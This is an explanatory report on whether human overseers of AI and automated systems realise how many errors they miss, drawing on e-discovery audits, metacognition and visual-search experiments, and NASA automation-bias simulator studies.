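# Do human overseers know how many AI errors they are missing?

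## What would it mean for an overseer to know how many errors get past them?

Human oversight of automated systems often means that a person checks a machine's output, such as a translation, a summary of a medical visit or computer code, and decides whether it passes. This report calls that person an overseer or reviewer. It also uses these terms for people who check other people's work, because much of the older evidence concerns them. Hospitals, law firms, software companies and online platforms depend on reviewers. In one medical project, a language model drafts plain-language letters for cancer patients and clinicians correct the drafts. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* points out that this workflow assumes the clinicians will detect every critical error before the patient sees the letter. It also warns that this assumption may be undermined by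 automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

If the assumption failed, the clinicians might not notice. Reviewers remember the errors they caught because they had to act on each one. A miss is an error that the reviewer let pass without acting, and it looks like a correct item unless someone comes back to it later. In a 2005 passage that The Psychologist reproduces, the psychologists Caputo and Dunning make a similar point about problem-solving in general. They argue that people cannot really know how well they have done, because they cannot easily know which solutions they failed to find.

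A study of lawyers shows how large the resulting gap can be. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) followed two defence lawyers and two paralegals as they searched just under 40,000 documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers required each search to find at least 75% of the relevant documents. The paralegals ran queries until a lawyer, after reading the results, stated in writing that they were satisfactory. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from promising parts of the unretrieved material and had the lawyers judge those documents without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate, because the samples covered only part of the unretrieved material.

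The lawyers knew the case well, and they were astonished. They had seen only the retrieved documents, on average 79% of which were relevant, and not the memos in which people close to the accident called it an "unfortunate situation" and never used the word "accident". Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers assumed they had found most of the relevant documents because most of the documents they retrieved were relevant. To test this, they looked at the searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt. Those results were somewhat more relevant than average (85.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation remains only plausible. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites a 2009 experiment in which the gap between belief and performance was nearly as wide. Most participants reported having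 found 51–60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%.

The lawyers were searching and never saw the documents they missed, whereas a reviewer who is checking items has usually looked at the one containing the missed error and might still have some doubt about it. Whether such doubt remains is an empirical question, and studying it requires distinct terms for several similar-sounding quantities.

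### One thousand outputs

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches 30 of the errors and misses 20. She never marks a correct output as wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marks as wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reviewer passes | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The prevalence of errors, the share of items that contain one, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, the share of errors the reviewer found, is 30 of 50, or 60%. The miss rate, the share she did not find, is 20 of 50, or 40%. The detection and miss rates always sum to 100%. The residual error rate, the share of passed items that contain an error, is 20 of 970, or 2.1%.

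So the same 20 misses are 40% of the errors but 2.1% of the passed items. A customer who receives one of the passed outputs cares about the 2.1%, which is the residual error rate. A manager who wants to know what the reviewer contributes needs the 40%, because the residual error rate depends heavily on how good the outputs were before anyone checked them. If a fraction *p* of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the errors with no false alarms, the residual error rate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For a reviewer who always catches 60% of errors, that rate falls to 0.4% if only 1% of the machine's outputs are wrong and rises to 9.1% if 20% are wrong.

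Grossman and Cormack describe an extreme case in which 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant and a "vacuous" review labels every document irrelevant. The review misses every relevant document, yet 99% of its labels are correct, and only 1% of the documents it sets aside are relevant. Lawyers call this last figure "elusion", and it is the same as the residual error rate. Grossman and Cormack write that lawyers commonly cite a small elusion figure as evidence of a good review, but that the figure by itself conveys no useful information.

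In medicine, the same set of misses can be reported as two very different rates. *Characteristics of breast cancers detected by screening mammography in Taiwan* covers 26,103 women who had a first screening at one hospital between 2012 and 2016. It reports a sensitivity (the detection rate) of 84.9%, so the screening missed about 15% of the cancers. It also reports a "false negative rate" of 0.235%. The two figures are consistent if the screening missed about 49 of the 325 cancers and the second figure divides those 49 by the roughly 20,800 women whom the hospital did not call back. A reader who saw only the 0.235% could easily think the screening was nearly perfect.

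An overseer also can't judge how many errors they miss by how often their flags are correct. In the worked example, every item the reviewer marked as wrong was wrong, but she still missed 40% of the errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 (83%). When the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, the system found 60% of them.

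### Three questions about confidence

If we ask the reviewer how sure she is that she did the job well, we could mean three different things, and studies often mix them.

It could mean that the overseer can accurately estimate what share of the errors she found. Suppose she found 60% of them. If she says 90%, her self-estimate is 30 percentage points too high.

It could also mean that the overseer's confidence in each decision is right on average. Psychologists call this agreement between stated confidence and actual success "calibration". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if the average prediction is a 60% chance of rain and it rains on 60% of days in the long run. Suppose our reviewer is 98% sure of each item she passes. Of those 970 items, 950 (97.9%) are correct, so she is almost perfectly calibrated.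 She may still have no idea that 40% of the errors got past her. Her 98% comes more from the machine's accuracy than from her reviewing, since 95% of the outputs were correct before she looked at any of them.

In principle she could work out her miss rate. If she is 98% sure of each of the 970 items, she should expect about 19 misses. With 30 catches, that implies a detection rate of 61%, which is nearly right. But the result depends heavily on her exact confidence. At 99% the same calculation gives a detection rate of 76%, and at 97% it gives 51%. Being one point off would not normally count as bad calibration, but when errors are rare, it is enough to make a mediocre detection rate look respectable.

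Third, knowing could also mean that she is less confident in the decisions she gets wrong than in those she gets right. The degree to which confidence separates the two is called resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes a simple measure of this, average confidence on correct responses minus average confidence on incorrect ones. A reviewer who is 98% sure of everything she passes scores zero on it. Her confidence gives a colleague no guide to which passed items to recheck, and rechecking 50 at random would find about one of the 20 misses.

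A second imaginary reviewer makes the same decisions but with different levels of confidence. He is only 80% sure of 50 of the passed items, and 10 of those are wrong. He is 99% sure of the other 920, and 10 of those are wrong too. His average confidence is also 98%, and he is just as well calibrated. But a colleague who rechecks his 50 doubtful items will find half of the misses.

The opposite combination is also possible. Fleming and Lau describe someone who takes a general knowledge test and gets 60% of the answers right. She is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. She is far too confident overall, but her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. This kind of overconfidence is easier to fix than poor sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which deals with the confidence that AI systems report, notes that rescaling the numbers can often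 correct calibration afterwards, whereas better sensitivity typically requires changes to the system itself. Rescaling works for people too. A supervisor who knows that a reviewer's "98%" usually means 90% can read it as 90%, but rescaling won't show which items to check again.

The Brier score, used in forecasting research, combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores mean better judgments. Fleming and Lau break it down as *O* + *C* − *R*. *O* equals *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the overall share of right decisions. *C* is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each level of stated confidence and the share of decisions at that level that were right. *R* is resolution, the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall.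 For both imaginary reviewers *C* is practically zero. *R* is zero for the first and 0.0017 for the second, so their scores are 0.0202 and 0.0184. The scores differ only slightly, even though the second reviewer's doubts lead to half the misses and the first's are no help in finding them. This is a reason to be wary of studies that reduce confidence to one averaged score.

None of the three answers can replace another. A reviewer whose employer had audited her work could correctly say that she catches 60% of errors without knowing where any of her misses were. An overall self-rating also can't replace item-by-item confidence. Fleming and Lau point out that when an overall rating is too high, it may reflect a general reluctance to rate oneself poorly or a real blindness to one's own errors, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

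The wording of the overall question matters too. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* says calibration can be assessed by asking people what percentage of items they got right or by averaging their confidence over single items. Asking for the percentage right makes sense in a memory test, where a person can fail on any item. But a reviewer who faced 950 correct items and 50 wrong ones can truthfully answer "98%" while telling the questioner almost nothing about the 50.

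Psychologists also distinguish "local" confidence in single decisions from "global" estimates of one's own performance (*The future of metacognition research*). The experiments in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* suggest that people base their global estimates partly on local confidence, even without feedback. If a reviewer felt as sure about the decisions where she missed an error as about all her others, a global estimate formed this way would not account for the missed errors.

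### Finding the misses

To check any of these answers, researchers need ground truth, the best available record of which items contain errors. This record may be wrong in places, since Grossman and Cormack report that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time.

Researchers have four main ways to learn of misses. They can plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewer finds. Litvak (2026) did this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* with 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, and single AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Researchers can also have a second reader check the same items for errors the first one passed. They can wait for later outcomes, as in *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening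 Program*, which counts a miss when a woman is diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of a negative mammogram. Or they can audit a sample of the passed items, roughly as Blair and Maron did with the documents their lawyers had never retrieved.

### Speed, skill and trust

An overseer's estimate of misses has to be a figure that can be compared with the 20 or the 40% in the worked example and found too high or too low. Many studies of oversight ask people how they felt about the work but not what share of the errors they think they found, so the answers are not estimates of misses.

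Overseers can feel that they worked quickly and smoothly without knowing how many errors they missed, though the feeling may influence their estimate. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* analysed data from about 3,400 people doing a perceptual task. Their overall self-ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03) and were slightly higher among people who responded faster. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because both correlations are tiny and the task's difficulty varied from person to person, but it shows that self-ratings can rise with speed while barely tracking accuracy.

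Overseers can correctly believe that they are skilled without knowing what share of the errors they miss. A careful proofreader can miss more errors in a hard text than a careless one misses in an easy text. Even someone who rates their own skill at eight out of ten is not claiming to have found 80% of the errors.

Trust in the tool is a belief about prevalence, or how often the machine errs before review. It is the belief most easily confused with an estimate of misses, because both concern errors. In the worked example, a reviewer who thinks the machine is right 95% of the time is correct whether she catches all 50 errors or none. The physicians in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* used software that writes up patient visits. Most said they were responsible for finding and correcting its mistakes, but some admitted that they probably trusted it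 more than they should. One assumed that it accurately captured visits in languages the physician did not speak. The software may well have done so, but the physician could not check those notes against what the patient had said, and so could not have caught any errors in them.

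## Can a person tell a clean item from an error they failed to see?

A reviewer can pick out some of her misses afterwards only if she was less sure about them than about the correct outputs. Psychologists study a simpler version of this problem by showing people an image that may contain a target, then asking whether the target was there and how confident they are. An "absent" answer is a miss if the image had a target and a correct rejection if it didn't.

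### "I would have noticed it"

To judge that an item is clean, a person has to reason that she would have noticed an error if there had been one. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that such judgments rest on beliefs about one's own perception. One example is a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a strong smell. She smells nothing, wonders whether her nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin. She can smell it, so she becomes surer that there are no durians nearby, although she has learned nothing new about the shop.

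Mazor also describes memory experiments by Strack and colleagues, who led one group to think that common words are easier to remember and another to think that rare words are. In a later test, people in the first group were more likely to say that a common word had not been on the list. By the same logic, a reviewer who believes she would spot any wrong dose will readily conclude that a letter contains none, even if she is less observant than she thinks.

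### Confidence after "present" and "absent"

Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, showed 35 people in a brain scanner patches of visual noise for 33 milliseconds each. Half of the patches also contained a faint striped pattern, and people said whether it was present. The researchers adjusted the difficulty, and people answered correctly 75% of the time. People gave the highest of six confidence ratings to 46% of their "present" answers but only 26% of their "absent" answers.

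The ratings after "absent" also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. To measure this, the researchers plot, for each confidence level, the share of right answers with at least that much confidence against the share of wrong answers with at least that much. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. In the earlier example, the reviewer who was 98% sure of everything she passed scores 0.5 on her passed items, and the reviewer who doubted 50 of his passed items scores 0.73.

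In the scanner study, people's confidence was much more informative after they answered "present" than after they answered "absent". The average difference within a person was about 1.3 times the standard deviation of those differences. Compared with a task in which the same people judged which way a pattern was tilted, their confidence was clearly less informative after "absent", but not reliably more informative after "present".

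*Stage 2 Registered Report* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) reports a smaller gap, about half a standard deviation, in an online version with 105 people. The area was 0.75 after "present" and 0.68 after "absent", so people who said "absent" still had some sense of when they were wrong.

In a harder task, even that sense disappeared. Men and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, analysed responses from 22 students who searched two patches of noise for a tiny target, with 0.8 seconds for each patch. The students said whether each patch had contained the target, then chose the answer they felt surer about. When they had correctly reported a target in one patch and missed one in the other, they chose the correct answer 71% of the time. When they had correctly called one patch empty and missed a target in the other, they chose the correct answer 52% of the time, which is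 not reliably better than chance.

Asking the students which of two "absent" answers they trusted more is close to asking a reviewer which of two passed items worries her more. But the students found only about 36% of the targets in medium-sized patches, so they may have had too little information to judge anything well. They did know that larger patches were riskier. When they answered "absent" to both patches, they tended to trust their answer about the smaller one, and they missed fewer targets in small patches.

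### Why an "absent" answer carries less information

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such tasks, assumes that each look at an image produces some amount of evidence for a target. This amount varies randomly, even when there is no target. The person sets a cutoff, called the criterion, and answers "present" when the evidence exceeds it. The further the evidence is from the cutoff in either direction, the more confident she is in her answer.

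In Mazor's simulations, the evidence from empty images averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A target raises the average to 3. Some targets produce stronger evidence than others, so the standard deviation rises to about 1.4. This is the "unequal variance" version of the theory. Suppose a person sees 1,000 images with a target and 1,000 without, and sets her cutoff at 1.4, the value that gives her the most correct answers. She calls herself "very sure" when the evidence is more than 2 units from the cutoff.

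| Answer | Right | Very sure and right | Wrong | Very sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Present" | 871 | 389 | 81 | 0 |
| "Absent" | 919 | 274 | 129 | 5 |

When she is very sure that a target was present, she is almost always right. A vivid target can push the evidence further above the cutoff than an empty image can push it below, so she is very sure of fewer of her "absent" answers. A few of these confident answers are misses. The other 124 misses are mixed in with 645 correct rejections, and she was less than very sure about all of them. The two rows would look alike if targets did not vary in strength and she favoured neither answer.

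The area under the curve also depends on how easy the task is, so researchers often use meta-d′ instead. It builds on d′, which measures how well a person detects targets. When both kinds of image produce equally variable evidence, d′ is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence used all the evidence behind each answer, would need to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. If someone has a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.75, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, and her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with half her sensitivity. This ratio is useful for comparing people's self-knowledge, but the area is more useful for deciding which items to recheck, because a poor detector with a perfect ratio still has little idea which targets she missed.

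In the online experiment, Mazor and colleagues estimated that the evidence was more variable when a target was present. People with a larger difference in variability also had a larger gap in confidence (a correlation of 0.64). But both estimates came from the same confidence ratings, so the correlation does not explain why the gap exists.

### Where the gap disappears

The online study mainly tested whether the gap extends to other kinds of absence. In six planned experiments with at least 106 people each, participants told apart pairs such as Q and O, where one letter has a stroke that the other lacks. None of the six showed the predicted gap beyond what a general bias towards one answer could produce. With C and O the gap was reversed, and confidence was more informative after "O", which the researchers had classed as the absence of a feature. So there is good evidence for a gap when people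 look for a pattern in noise, but the evidence does not support a general rule about all kinds of absence.

The gap also depends on why people miss the target. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* compared degraded images with the "attentional blink", a brief lapse in attention after the first of two images shown in quick succession. It found that people's confidence was more informative when the difficulty came from the lapse in attention. Mazor suggests that people can sense when their attention drops and become less confident, but can't sense what information a degraded image has lost. If so, a reviewer may have good reason to doubt a page she read while distracted, but may get no similar warning about an error she read attentively and failed to recognise.

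Some evidence also comes from outside vision. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* identifies confidence after "no" answers as a likely weak point, especially in a memory task. In *I know that I know*, people judged sequences they had learned, mixed with foils. They were more confident when right than when wrong about the learned sequences, but with foils they were more often surer when wrong.

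### When targets are rare

In most of these experiments, half of the images contained a target. Reviewers usually face far fewer errors, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made this "low-prevalence effect" well known (described in Fleck and Mitroff, 2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). People searching displays somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers too.

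People do not seem to become worse at telling targets from other things when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity moved people's criterion towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

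The signal detection example shows why such a shift can be reasonable. If only 5% of images contain a target, a person gets the most answers right by raising her cutoff from 1.4 to about 2.6. She will then miss 38% of targets instead of 13%, but 98% of her answers will be right instead of 92%. She could correctly feel that she is almost always right while missing nearly three times as many targets as before.

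People also stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in many misses, people answered "absent" without ever looking at the target. Eye-tracking studies also show that when people look straight at a target, they reject it more often if it is rare.

Any particular kind of error is even rarer than errors in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rare targets are even easier to miss when they are vague. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for both specific objects and broad categories of object. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people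 missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. A reviewer told to find "any mistake" in a document is looking for a target that is both rare and vague.

### Do searchers notice their misses?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people saw many of the rare targets but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial. When 2% of displays contained a tool, people without the correction key missed 31% of the tools. People with the key missed 27% at first, but only 10% after corrections. They noticed more than half of their misses almost at once, without being told. Only ten people had the key, and each saw 20 rare targets, so the exact share is uncertain.

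Other evidence suggests that haste is only part of the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, and the only method that worked was showing short bursts of common targets with feedback. Fleck and Mitroff reply that people who had to slow down may have just started searching later. But their explanation can't account for targets that people never looked at, and a correction key would not help with those.

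Slips that people notice at once probably matter less in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so a hasty keypress is unlikely to explain their misses. The same should apply to someone who spends several minutes reviewing a letter or a piece of code. Such a reviewer probably never noticed most of the errors she missed, or didn't recognise them as errors.

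People may still be able to report that their attention wandered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering explained much of the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare), though the researchers believe rarity also has some direct influence. They did not control when people's minds wandered, and someone who half-noticed a miss might have blamed it on mind wandering afterwards. If the result holds, asking reviewers when they were distracted could help locate some misses.

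### What reviewers hear about their misses

A missed error looks like a correct pass at the time, so a reviewer in ordinary work learns of it only if somebody later finds it, traces it to her and tells her. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example learns of 2 of her 20 misses. She then knows of 30 catches and 2 misses, which suggests a detection rate of 94% when the true rate is 60%.

A lack of feedback can therefore explain why reviewers don't learn their miss rate, but it doesn't explain the low-prevalence effect well. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback that emphasises misses can reduce the shift. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with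 constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in real work. However, Fleck and Mitroff, and also Dewis and colleagues, still found the effect when they gave no feedback.

### From faint images to documents and code

Checking a document or a program is very different from glimpsing a faint pattern. The error is usually clearly visible, and the reviewer can reread the text, redo a calculation or consult the source. None of the experiments above tested this kind of work, so any conclusions about it are inferences.

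Mazor, drawing on the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, distinguishes questions where direct evidence can support either answer from those where it can support only one. A clock, for example, can show that it is before three o'clock or that it is after. Similarly, a reviewer who compares the dose in a letter with the patient's chart has direct evidence if the dose is right, and does not need to assume that she would have noticed a wrong one. But when asked whether anything else is wrong with the letter, she can answer "no" only on the grounds that she noticed nothing. The weakness of "absent" judgments should therefore matter less for specific checks than for a general search for errors.

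Precise expectations also help people notice what is missing. In Mazor's example, anyone who sees I followed by K in the alphabet notices at once that J is missing. A reviewer who knows that every letter must include a follow-up date should likewise quickly notice a letter without one. But she has no such expectation about a side effect she has never heard of, even if the letter should have mentioned it.

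How much a second look helps depends on whether people miss the same errors each time. If a reviewer misses 40% of errors on each reading, two readings will miss only 16% if her misses are random, but still 40% if she misses the same errors both times. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but missed more of the hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A typing error that a reviewer skipped is probably like the clearly visible targets, so rereading may well catch it. An error that she lacks the knowledge to recognise will look correct however often she reads it, and rereading may only make her more confident that the item is clean.

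## Do people who monitor automation realise when they have missed a failure?

Pilots and control-room operators usually have a computer that watches for faults alongside them. If an operator leaves the watching to the computer, the lack of an alarm is her only reason to believe that all is well. The fact that she noticed nothing wrong herself can seem like a second reason, but it isn't one if she wasn't looking for faults.

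Researchers who study automation bias distinguish between omission errors, where the system fails to announce a problem and the person doesn't act, and commission errors, where the system gives a wrong warning or instruction and the person follows it without checking or despite better information. Both are misses, because the person was supposed to catch the machine's error and didn't. Researchers can learn more about what people believed from commission errors, because they can ask people why they acted as they did.

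### The false engine fire

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA on a series of simulator experiments. In one, pilots flew with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the system that reports engine trouble falsely announced a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

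Some of the pilots apparently didn't know that they had broken their own rule. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes a "phantom memory" that she and her colleagues found in this research and again in a 2001 study of air crews. Pilots remembered several indicators confirming the fire, which the simulator had not shown, and gave these as their reason for shutting down the engine.

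This is direct evidence that people can be wrong about their own checking, because the researchers could compare what pilots remembered with what had been on the displays. But the pilots were recalling one event, not saying how many failures they had caught, so it doesn't measure how well they estimate their misses. Mosier also doesn't say how many pilots had these memories.

It is also unclear whether a pilot believed she saw the other indicators before she shut down the engine or filled them in later, when the researchers asked her to explain herself. The reminder about the five indicators could have made them easier to imagine. Either way, if a supervisor asks her whether she confirmed the fire, she will sincerely answer that she did.

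Mosier thinks experience can make this worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. If she is right, the people a supervisor would most readily believe do not necessarily remember their checks most accurately.

### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things when they work without automation, so the false fire does not show whether automation makes them less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the experiment in detail.

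Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and press another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The 100 marker and gauge events were spread over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

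| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than the students without it, although both groups had the same gauges and map. (Skitka writes in her discussion that the students with the aid responded correctly to 65% of these events, but the average she reports implies 59%.) Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

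The aid still improved performance overall, so relying on it was reasonable, but the students added little to it. A student who always followed the aid would have been right on 88 of the 100 events. The students who had the aid averaged 88.67, less than one event better. They corrected between five and six of its 12 failures, but went wrong on about five of the 88 events where it was right.

The questionnaire at the end asked the students how often the aid had failed, not how many events they had missed. They estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. So they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, and still missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce. People can believe a warning that a tool is unreliable without getting any better at catching its errors.

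The students' other answers come closer to self-assessment. Students who had followed more wrong instructions tended to agree more strongly that the aid had helped them respond accurately (a correlation of 0.59 among 39 students). They also tended to give lower estimates of how often the instructions had been wrong (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's summary reverses this link with perceived reliability, but her figures support the direction given here.

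There are two plausible explanations. Students who thought highly of the aid may have checked it less, or they may have thought highly of it because they didn't notice its errors. The experiment can't separate the two, and both may be true. If the second is true, people who miss an aid's errors will tend to believe it is a good one.

The two groups rated the task as equally difficult, on a scale that included a question about feeling nervous about their performance. We shouldn't read much into this, because the students with the aid did slightly better overall and had little reason to feel worse. But they apparently did not sense that they were doing badly at one part of the task.

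### Two people watching

A second person seems an obvious remedy, at least if the two tend to miss different events. They could also correct each other's memories.

Skitka and her colleagues tested 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid did not announce (31%) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error.

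One explanation is that people make less effort when others share the work. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The multiplication problems must also have taken some of the second student's attention, so a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have helped more, though real co-pilots do have other tasks.

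The researchers also tried three kinds of guidance. Telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not reduce omission errors. This is perhaps because an instruction on the screen can remind a person to be suspicious of it, whereas there is no such reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

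This experiment counted the students' errors but did not compare them with what the students believed about their own monitoring. The evidence on what crews believe comes from the 2001 study of professional pilots, in which Mosier reports that phantom memories appeared again. NASA's study of pilots in crews shows that having a colleague doesn't eliminate these false memories, but it can't show whether a colleague makes them rarer because it had no comparison group of pilots flying alone.

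### Not looking, and looking without taking it in

The people who followed wrong instructions may not have looked at the other information, or they may have seen it and decided to trust the computer. The difference matters for whether they realise what they missed, because someone who consciously trusted the computer over a gauge ought to remember that the two conflicted.

To find out, Skitka gave 70 students both the computer's advice and the gauge readings, so that they did not have to look for either. She asked them to imagine flying a plane with two engines, in which the computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and each time Skitka stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so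 there was no general preference for the computer, and most students chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably acted without checking the gauges, rather than weighing them and rejecting them. The inference is reasonable, but the students were reading scenarios at a desk, with no joystick to handle and no time pressure.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review earlier experiments and argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. "Complacency" here means monitoring a task less well when a machine performs it than when a person does it by hand. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Operators then shift their attention from the work the machine seems to be handling to the work only they can do. Both experts and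 beginners do this, and practice alone does not prevent it.

One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. Students with the aid did not steer significantly more accurately than students without it, though they should have if the aid had let them move their attention from the gauges to the joystick. Perhaps the benefit was too small to detect, or the students did not put the attention they saved into anything else.

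People can look at a display and still miss a failure on it. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which researchers moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, or laid it over the display that people were using to steer. People still monitored it poorly. In one cockpit simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

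An Airbus A320 may have crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing most of those on board, because its pilots didn't notice that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. Investigators believe that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode the autopilot was in, the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the plane hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The automation itself did not fail, since it did what the pilots had told it to do. But Mosier points out that the two set-ups look very much alike in the cockpit, and anyone who glanced at the number would have seen the digits they expected.

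The attention account therefore implies that asking people whether they checked is a poor test. An operator who never looked at a display might remember not looking, although the phantom memories suggest that some people won't. An operator who looked while thinking about something else remembers looking but doesn't remember a problem. She can truthfully report that she checked the display and that it seemed fine, and eye-tracking data would confirm that she looked.

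Pilots tend to investigate contradictory cockpit information, but only if they notice the contradiction. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots had to diagnose problems from cockpit information. When the indicators disagreed, the pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed problems less accurately.

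Some failures produce few noticeable signs. A China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while cruising off San Francisco, and the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level. The crew could not easily see how much it was compensating. When they switched it off, the plane fell about 30,000 feet before they regained control. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested whether pilots notice gradual problems like this sooner when flying by hand. They put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator in which one engine slowly failed or ice built up. This measures how quickly pilots detect problems, so the results would not show whether pilots know how much they fail to detect.

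### Feeling responsible

According to Mosier, pilots who felt more accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more often that it was working and made fewer errors. Similarly, the students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66).

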